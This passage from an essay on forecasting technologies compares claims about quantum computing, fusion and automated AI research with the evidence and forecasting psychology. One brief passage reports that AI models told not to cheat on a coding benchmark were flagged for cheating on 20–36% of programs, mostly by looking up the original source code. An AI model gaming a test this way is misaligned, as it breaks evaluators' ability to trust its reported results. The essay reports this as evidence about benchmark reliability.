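| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Under 100,000 | About a month | The same error rate, but with each qubit connected to as many as ten others |
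| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Never suffer one of the two kinds of error |

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that such devices may be harder to build than larger ones with simpler requirements. The estimates also depend heavily on the error rate. Suppose the error rate of a distance-7 code must fall by a factor of a billion. If each increase of 2 in distance divides the error rate by 10, the code must grow to distance 25, which takes 1,249 physical qubits per logical qubit. If each increase divides it by only 2.14, as on Google's chip, the code needs distance 63 and 7,937 physical qubits. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) calculates that at the error rates of real superconducting machines, breaking RSA-2048 would typically take 4.6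 times as many qubits as the conventional estimate, with a fortyfold range of uncertainty.

The size of the remaining gap depends on what one counts. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Atom Computing has built systems with more than 1,200 qubits. Gidney's machine would need about 800 times as many qubits as that, and about 9,500 times as many as Google's 105-qubit chip. But *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* describes a design less than twice the size of the largest array of trapped atoms. That comparison makes a quantum computer look very close, but only because it compares atoms that have been held in place with atoms that would have to run a very long calculation.

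### An official audit

Since 2024 DARPA, the agency behind the desert races for driverless cars, has been checking quantum companies' plans through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. The question is whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than it costs to run. DARPA divides the work into three stages:

| Stage | What the company must do | Maximum funding |
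|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a useful machine and a plausible way to build it soon | $1 million |
| B | Produce a research plan, with its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million |
| C | Work with government testers to verify that the machine can be built as designed and will work as intended | $300 million |

In stage C, the testers examine components, subsystems and algorithms, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DARPA announces 15 companies selected for first phase*. This resembles the independent review that GAO recommends for readiness levels, but the testers start from a complete design and check whether the parts will combine to achieve it.

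DARPA has assessed more than 20 organisations, and six were in stage C by October 2026. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached that stage through an earlier pilot programme, and Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined them that month. Google was still in stage A, and Quantinuum was in stage B. The stages do not rank today's machines, because companies entered at different times and DARPA lists only those with a current contract.

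DARPA now considers it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, partly because the companies face different obstacles. This is compatible with low odds for each one. If six companies each had an 11% chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.89⁶ = 50%.

A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect a useful quantum computer while doubting every particular company's promise to build one.

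### Fusion needs three things at once

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to make helium and a neutron. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. The neutron carries away four-fifths of the energy, and the helium nucleus stays in the plasma and heats it with the rest.

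In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good a plasma has to be to produce useful energy. The modern version of his condition for ignition, when the plasma keeps itself hot, is that heating by helium must at least match the loss of heat:

¼n²RE ≥ 3nT ÷ τ.

Here n is the density of the fuel nuclei, T is the temperature in units of energy, E is the energy of each helium nucleus, and R measures how readily the fuel reacts. The confinement time τ is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which it loses heat. Between about 100 and 200 million °C, R grows roughly as T², and the condition becomes a minimum for the "triple product":

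n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

A density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a temperature of 15 keV (about 170 million °C) and a confinement time of two seconds would be just enough.

Each of the three is achievable separately. Ordinary air is more than 100,000 times as dense as that plasma, and a vacuum flask keeps its heat for hours. Different fusion machines have exceeded 500 million °C (45 keV), densities of 10²¹ and confinement times of about a second. Multiplying these records gives about 15 times the triple product needed for ignition. But by early 2026, no single magnetic machine had achieved more than about half of what is needed, which Japan's JT-60U reached in 1996.

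One reason is that the three requirements conflict. In a tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic machine that most projects use, more heating shortens the confinement time, τ. According to a standard formula fitted to many machines, τ is proportional to P^−0.69, where P is the heating power. If operators double the heating at the same density, the temperature rises by about 24%, but the confinement time falls by 38%. The triple product therefore drops by 23%, which leaves the plasma further from ignition even if its temperature is a record.

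News reports about long-lasting plasmas can mislead in a similar way. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST kept a plasma going for 22 minutes, but its confinement time was a small fraction of a second, so operators had to replace the lost heat continuously.

### Ignition, and what the count leaves out

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California instead uses 192 laser beams to crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which reaches an enormous density for less than a billionth of a second. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and fusion released 3.15, a gain of 1.5. In April 2025 another shot released 8.6 megajoules, a gain of about 4.

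These figures count only the laser light that reached the target. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light. A power plant would also lose more than half of the fusion energy when turning heat into electricity. At 40% efficiency, the 2022 shot would have yielded 1.3 megajoules of electricity, less than 0.5% of what the lasers drew.

To break even on electricity, a laser plant needs

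gain × laser efficiency × generator efficiency ≥ 1.

NIF's lasers are about 0.7% efficient, so the gain would have to be about 360. Newer kinds of laser might reach 15%, which would lower the required gain to about 17, but nobody has built one with NIF's energy. NIF also needs hours between shots, while a plant would have to fire several times a second and hit a new, cheap target each time.

NIF therefore showed that ignition is possible in a laboratory. Efficient lasers, rapid firing and cheap targets are separate components, and each is at an earlier stage of development than ignition.

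### Fuel and walls

A plant that produced a gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year. The world's civilian stock is roughly half that. Most of it is a by-product of Canadian-designed nuclear reactors, and about 5.5% of the stock decays each year.

Fusion plants will therefore have to make their own tritium by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons strike it. This reaction is well established, so in one sense the part exists, but no fusion machine has yet made the tritium it burns. Each fusion reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons miss the lithium or get absorbed elsewhere. Designers plan to make up for these losses by adding lead or beryllium, which can turn one fast neutron into two. They also want the inner wall to be thin so that neutrons can pass through, but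 it must be thick enough to withstand heat and force.

A second gap is in testing the reactor's inner wall. Fusion neutrons carry several times as much energy as typical fission neutrons. They knock atoms out of place in the metal and create helium inside it, which can make it brittle. Over a few years in a power plant, every atom in the wall might be displaced dozens of times. In ITER, the large international tokamak in southern France, each would be displaced only about three times over the machine's whole life. Researchers can imitate the damage with fission reactors and ion beams, but no existing source produces enough neutrons of the right energy for a full test. A facility for such tests is under construction near Granada, Spain.

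### Seventy years of forecasts

| When | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, president of a UN conference on atomic energy | Controlled fusion energy within two decades | The first fusion gain above 1 came after 67 years |
| 1976 | US energy research agency | A demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on funding, or never at the lowest level | Funding later fell below the lowest level, and nobody built the plant |
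| 1980 | US Congress | A demonstration plant around 2000 | None |
| 2006 | ITER's members | First plasma in 2016 | Now planned for the 2030s |
| 2009 | NIF | Ignition by 2012 | Ignition in 2022 |
| 2021 | Helion, a private company | Net electricity in 2024 | None by early 2026 |

The 1976 forecast was conditional, like George Low's for Apollo, but its condition was never met. Its failure is weak evidence that fusion scientists misjudged the technology, but still good evidence that fusion was not close.

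Between the late 1960s and 1996, fusion researchers raised the best triple product in a tokamak roughly 10,000-fold. Progress on that measure then stopped for decades, largely because the next step required a much larger machine and the world built only one, ITER. Someone who extrapolated the trend in 1996 would have expected ignition within a few years.

ITER is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. Under the schedule it published in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and full operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

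Private companies hope to move faster by building smaller machines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems uses newer superconductors that allow stronger magnets. At the same ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre grows as the fourth power of the magnetic field. The field in the company's SPARC machine is about 2.3 times ITER's, so it would produce about 28 times (2.3⁴) the power in the same volume. The company installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets in January 2026 and planned to start the machine in 2027, two years later than it had forecast in 2021. Helion, which has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, reported in February 2026 that its prototype had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million °C.

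### Is the rest only engineering?

Optimists in both fields can point to a physical theory that has passed its main tests. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) argues that engineering, rather than any fundamental limit, determines how noisy today's quantum computers are. In November 2025, IBM came close to claiming that all the parts exist when it announced that its 112-qubit Loon chip had demonstrated "all the key processor components" for a fault-tolerant quantum computer, according to The Quantum Insider's *IBM Reveals New Quantum Processors, Software and Algorithm Advances* (2025). Fusion optimists argue similarly, using the long record of tokamak experiments to predict that SPARC will produce several times as much fusion power as the heating power it absorbs.

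After that announcement, IBM still expected to take four years to get from testing components to delivering the large machine. IBM (2025) planned to test components in 2025, combine memory with logic in 2026, link two such modules in 2027 and deliver the large machine in 2029.

The other side accepts most of this physics but thinks the engineering is unsolved. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is controlling and reading out about a million qubits for tens of dollars per qubit. In most current designs, the wiring grows almost in proportion to the number of qubits, according to *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (2026). For qubits made from electron spins, *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that heat leaking in through the cables would limit one refrigerator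 to about 30,000 physical qubits, enough for a calculation on only 20 logical ones. The control instruments for a million qubits would draw about 15 megawatts. Designers hope to avoid this by letting many qubits share a wire.

Fusion has had such critics for decades. In 1983 Lawrence Lidsky, a fusion engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that even a successful deuterium–tritium reactor would be too large, complicated and expensive for electricity companies to want.

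The two sides disagree more about what "only engineering" means than about the facts. If it means that no discovery is missing, it is not yet true of fusion, because nobody knows how long a reactor wall will last under the full stream of neutrons. It is closer to true of quantum computers, although Google's unexplained bursts of errors show that larger machines can still reveal new physics. Quantum computing has also benefited from better algorithms, which have made the machine it needs twenty times smaller, whereas the triple product that fusion needs is fixed by physics.

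For quantum computers, the decisive result would be a single machine with about 100 logical qubits that can run any program, corrects its errors as it goes, and makes at most one error in ten billion operations. Troyer and colleagues estimate that quantum computers start to become useful at about this level. Breaking a large RSA key would be even more convincing, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. If errors stopped falling as the error-correcting codes grew, and no fix worked, that would be strong evidence against the optimists.

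For fusion, a SPARC plasma that releases much more energy than it absorbs would settle most of the argument about confinement in tokamaks. Settling the argument about power plants would still take a plant that sends more electricity to the grid than it uses, runs for months at a time, makes at least as much tritium as it burns, and replaces its inner wall rarely enough to make money.

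## Does the claim hold for AI that builds AI?

The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* describes Jack Clark as arguing, in a May 2026 essay, that the building blocks for AI systems to train their own successors are largely in place. This is a favourable case for treating existing building blocks as evidence that a technology is close. AI systems are mostly software, so people trying to automate AI research can often run a trial the same day, while fusion engineers may wait years for a machine in which to test their parts together.

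### Clark's argument

According to Clark, AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge it, find out what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. They also run many variations of existing experiments. For each skill this work requires, Clark uses benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to show how good AI has become.

| Skill | Test | Earlier result | Latest result in the essay |
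|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software | SWE-Bench | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code | CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Building models for data-science competitions | MLE-Bench | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Making a small language model train faster | Anthropic's own test | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |
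| Fine-tuning a small model | PostTrainBench | – | 25–28%, against 51% for humans |
| Working alone on long tasks | Time horizon | 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |

The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On the training test, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the model train four times faster.

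Two more skills on Clark's list have no standard score. One is writing kernels, the low-level code that makes chips carry out AI calculations efficiently. Clark cites several projects, including Meta's use of language models to write kernels for its own computers. The other is management. In products such as Claude Code, one AI agent can supervise several others.

Clark concludes that AI can automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering. He leaves open how much AI research it can automate, because research may need original ideas as well as engineering skill. But because ideas as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) are rare, he thinks an uncreative system could still improve itself, though more slowly.

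He expects the first demonstration within a year or two, probably with a model well behind the best ones, which cost far more and take many people to build. His 60% for the end of 2028 refers to a leading model that trains its own successor, and for 2027 he gives 30%. If the 30% means by the end of 2027, then someone who shares his view and has seen no such system by that date should give 2028 a chance of

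(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 43%.

### High scores on separate tests

Most of these tests measure one skill at a time, and some measure less than their descriptions suggest. CORE-Bench, for example, gives the AI system a paper's code. The system has to install the right software, run the code and find the answers in the output, but it doesn't have to write the experiment.

PostTrainBench is closer to the whole job. An agent gets a small model and has to improve its performance on a given benchmark by itself. AI also did worst here compared with people, with about half the human score. The comparison is demanding because the human versions came from expert teams at leading companies. Clark also describes a group of AI agents that beat Anthropic's own baseline on a problem in AI safety research, but only at a small scale, and their methods did not carry over to a production model.

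Clark writes that AI can now write the code for "pretty much any program". *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by a team mostly from Meta, tested this. It gave nine models 200 finished programs with their instructions but not their source code, and asked them to write programs that behave identically. Half of the originals had more than about 8,600 lines of code. The models had to choose the programming language, design the structure, write the code and work out what to check, without internet access. Hidden tests then compared the copies with the originals.

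No model completely reproduced any of the 200 programs. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six of them (3%). Models often got a large part of a program working, but they tended to put everything in one file with long functions, while the human programmers had divided the work into modules.

The standard was very strict. The median program had 770 tests, so a copy with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each one would pass them all only 46% of the time. The models also stopped early. They were allowed 1,000 steps, but runs with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 averaged only 16 model calls per program, at a cost of 33 cents. A more elaborate setup that kept the models working might have done better. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, so the score of zero applies to the spring of 2026. It is still good evidence that Clark's conclusion went further than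 his benchmarks supported, because SWE-Bench scores were already above 90% when models were failing to complete a single program from scratch.

### Why software may be different

In most technologies, people have to integrate the parts, since an engine, for example, can't redesign the wing it is attached to. But an AI system that writes code can also write the code that connects it to other software, run the result, read the error messages and try again. AI can therefore do some of its own integration, and it gets better at this as its parts improve.

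Trials are also fast, though they aren't always cheap. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Size is a much larger obstacle. An agent can test an idea on a small model many times a day, but a company can afford few full-size training runs, and some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one. At full size, AI development looks a little more like the X-33 program, which had only a handful of very expensive fuel tanks.

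Fast feedback also has to be reliable. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' attempts. An automated laboratory would have to tell real improvements from tricks like these without a person checking.

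Even if AI automates engineering completely, the rest of the work may limit the gain. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the remainder unchanged. The whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s).

If coding is half the work and becomes ten times faster, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that faster coding can speed up Anthropic's work only up to a limit if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Researchers can also change how they work when coding gets faster, for instance by testing five ideas instead of picking one, though that helps less if most of the extra ideas are bad.

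### What the companies have reported since May

Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about what AI's growing role in research meant. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers saw it as a sign that full automation was on the way, and others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. More AI-written code would fit both views, but an overall speed-up in progress would favour the first. Three companies have since published evidence about whether progress is speeding up.

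Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in October, although AI was automating some components of the work (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

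The 88% shows that Google was a long way from research with nobody involved. It doesn't measure how much work people still do, since steering a change might take a minute or a day.

Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

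Both statements could be true. If research gets harder as a field matures, progress might stay on its old trend only because AI helps. Each source also had a reason to lean the way it did. An executive benefits from impressive claims about new products, while a safety report that found rapid acceleration could commit the company to extra precautions.

OpenAI's reports were more positive but showed how uneven the parts still are. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

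In November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, according to Udinmwen. They did well at checking on training runs (79%) but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. Those failures count against Clark's claim even in its narrow form, because writing inference code is engineering. If the agents had an independent 46% chance of completing each of five tasks in a row, and nobody corrected their mistakes, they would complete all five only 2% of the time.

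### Twice as fast at Anthropic?

The best evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic, Clark's own company. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

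*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an estimate based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

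The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The tasks mostly have clear answers, and AI is strongest on tasks of that kind. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, the estimate is much better evidence than a set of benchmark scores, because it measures how fast the whole process is moving.

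Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, uses the report to argue that the company has already crossed that threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report in much the same way, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that new bottlenecks could appear.

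Whether acceleration compounds depends on how long each further doubling takes. Suppose the next doubling of the pace takes 12 months, and each one after that takes q times as long as the one before. If q is less than 1, all future doublings fit into

12 ÷ (1 − q) months.

That is 24 months if q is 0.5 and 60 months if q is 0.8. If q is 1 or more, the pace keeps rising but always stays finite. We can't estimate q from one doubling, because we need at least two to see whether they are getting shorter. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some reason to expect another doubling but little evidence about later ones.

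Separate evidence comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have found that loss falls with computing power C roughly as

loss = E + A × C^(−α),

where E is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are constants. Each doubling of C removes the same fraction of what is left above the floor, so with steady growth in computing the loss should fall more and more slowly. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that it has instead fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

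Something other than the usual growth in computing must have changed, but the loss figures don't show whether people or AI systems caused the change. The figures also cover only one company's models and one kind of text, OpenAI's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where OpenAI published the figures, says AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. That wording suggests OpenAI does not think the avalanche has started.

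### Choosing what to work on

Clark's list covers carrying out research but not deciding which research is worth doing. Two results from August 2026 suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at choosing it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, set AI agents at Anthropic to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already chosen the problems and found ways to measure them, so the agents could always measure their progress.

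*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, removed that advantage. It showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77% for a human. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored close to chance and one below it.

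The experts' choices are opinions, and some of the proposals they rejected might have turned out well. But while scores on coding tests were rising quickly, scores on this one didn't improve. The research group Epoch AI has more directly tested AI's ability to innovate. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early results on a test called InnovationEval that AI can't yet automate AI research.

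Such tests are also getting harder to design. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Forecasters will therefore have less benchmark evidence of the kind Clark used, and will have to rely more on what companies disclose about their own progress.

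### Does AI still need a breakthrough?

If good judgement about research is a missing building block, more of the same training might supply it, or it might take a new idea. AI researchers disagree about which, and they have the same disagreement about general AI, meaning systems with the full range of human mental abilities.

Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025 to start a company based on the view that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, said in a November 2025 interview that current methods would improve somewhat further and then stall, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. He said they need far more examples to learn, and fail in situations that a person would find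 only slightly different. He still expected a system that learns like a human within five to twenty years.

Others expect general AI much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in November 2026 that what he calls "Minimal AGI" had a better than even chance of arriving before 2028. His co-founder Demis Hassabis was reported in October to expect general AI within two to three years, though in January 2026 he had said that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. So people can agree that a part is missing and still disagree about how long it will take to find, as physicists might have about the blue LED in 1990.

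Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system that passed would remove most doubts about whether AI can have original ideas.

Some of the evidence comes from mathematics. In one project that Clark describes, a Gemini model tried about 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians involved considered mildly interesting. In another, researchers from Google DeepMind and three universities published a new proof that they had found with "very substantial input" from Gemini and related tools. Clark sees these as possible signs of creativity, but allows that mathematics may be unusually well suited to AI. One possible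 reason is that a mathematician or a computer can check a proof step by step, whereas testing an idea for training a large model may require an expensive experiment. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that AI can choose experiments well than that it can solve problems somebody has already stated.

AI that builds AI also doesn't have to be general. It can write training code without a model of the physical world, so Clark could be right about automated research even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence. And if AI research does need a breakthrough, partly automating the research might lead to it sooner.

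Clark writes that if no AI system can train its own successor by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current approach. But it could also be because the companies chose to keep people involved. Kavukcuoglu says Google will keep human oversight, and OpenAI writes that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue. A fairer test would be whether an AI system can train a small model from start to finish that beats one experts trained with the same computing budget. Outside researchers could afford to repeat that experiment.

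## How far should the claim move a forecast?

A list of finished parts makes a technology seem closer than it is, partly because people misjudge how likely it is that several things will all go right. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, studied this by asking people to choose between gambles. In one gamble, they won if they drew a red marble from an urn in which half the marbles were red. In another, they had to draw red seven times in a row from an urn in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second gamble, although its chance of success is only

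0.9⁷ = 48%.

They also preferred the single draw to a gamble on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from an urn with 10% red marbles, which succeeds 52% of the time. In both cases, people judged the gamble's overall chance of success to be closer to the chance of success on one of its draws than it really was.

The odds were so close that a wrong choice cost very little, so these gambles show the direction of people's error but not its size. The error could be much larger for a technology. Suppose seven problems remain, each with an independent 90% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all seven is only 48%, so someone who feels 90% sure that the whole project will succeed should be only 48% sure.

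### Forecasting from a plan

People also forecast by imagining how the work will go, and they seldom imagine anything going wrong. As a result, they expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56, and only 30% finished by the date they gave. Even when they had to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted only 49 days. The averages leave out four students who had not finished two semesters later.

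The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77). If engineers are similar, their judgment about which of two components will take longer is more reliable than their date for either.

In another experiment, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. Plans for doing the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3% and past experience 7%. Someone with a list of finished components can easily think the same way. They can picture engineers joining the components, but not the problems that nobody will discover until the engineers try.

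Reminding people of the past did not help much. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment with a deadline one or two weeks away. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Others also had to describe how they could plausibly finish this assignment at their usual time.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished on time | Average error in days |
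|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Linked past work to this assignment | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Only the students who linked the past to the present lost their optimistic bias. Their predictions still missed by as much as before, because they were now too late about as often as too early. A forecaster who corrects for optimism should therefore expect a less biased estimate, but not a more precise one.

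The participants were students whose tasks took days or weeks. *Backward planning* notes that other researchers have since found the same bias in many personal, academic and work tasks, and an older study found it in engineers who overhauled equipment at power stations. None of this research was on inventions. Outsiders' predictions can also be wrong. When people predicted how long someone else would take, they relied more on that person's past and overestimated the time.

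### The opposite mistake

A forecaster can correct for the error in the urn experiment by breaking a project into steps and multiplying their chances, but this is easy to overdo. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an article from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, so the chance of passing all six was 1 in 64, or about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. On Silver's figures, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

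The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence that the 2% estimate was wrong than Trump's eventual win is, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Passing four stages had revealed a lot about Trump's strength, and an estimate for the later stages should have assumed that strength from the start.

Success at one step of an engineering project can also be a sign that the team is good or has enough money. Suppose a project has five steps left, and its team is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance at each step, or weak, with a 45% chance. Each step has a 70% chance on average, and multiplying five of these gives 17%. But the correct figure is

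½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.45⁵ = 40%,

because a strong team will probably complete every step. After watching the team complete four steps, a forecaster should give the fifth a 93% chance.

Yudkowsky adds that people avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. If a project has 20 steps and each really has a 99.5% chance of succeeding, all of them will succeed 90% of the time. A cautious forecaster who writes 95% for each step gets 36% for the whole project.

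People who multiply the probabilities of each step also tend to forget that there may be another route. Engineers made white LEDs without red and green diodes, and reusable rockets without the composite tank that the X-33 needed. But counting many routes can make an estimate too high, as the title *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten need the same missing component, and there is only a 20% chance that anyone will develop it, that chance can't be more than 20%.

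It is debatable whether this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky also attacked an estimate by Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that the other routes suggested to him were much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before calling it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used such breakdowns all the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is sound if those probabilities are right. A forecaster can check them against a second estimate based on how similar projects turned out, and look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

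### How technology forecasts have scored

Several researchers have scored old forecasts about technology, but they counted success in different ways.

| Study | How far ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The same | 14% |
| Albright | 33 years | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
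| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | The technology existed by 2020 | 76% |

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared nine features of forecasts. Only the method and how far ahead the forecast was made had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. The parts claim is usually an expert's judgement about what is feasible, so this result suggests giving it more weight on whether a technology will arrive than on when.

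*BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) describes a project that checked 310 forecasts at first and 1,055 after an extension in 2012. Six of the eight forecasting methods in the extended study did better than a random guess. A forecast counted as a success if it missed by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a forecast made in 2000 that a technology would arrive in 2010 succeeded if it arrived between 2007 and 2013. Long-range forecasts did much worse than short-range ones, even though this rule gave them a wider window.

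Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which is a reason not to automatically move every technology forecast later. But a comparison of dates could miss the most optimistic predictions, because an event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast.

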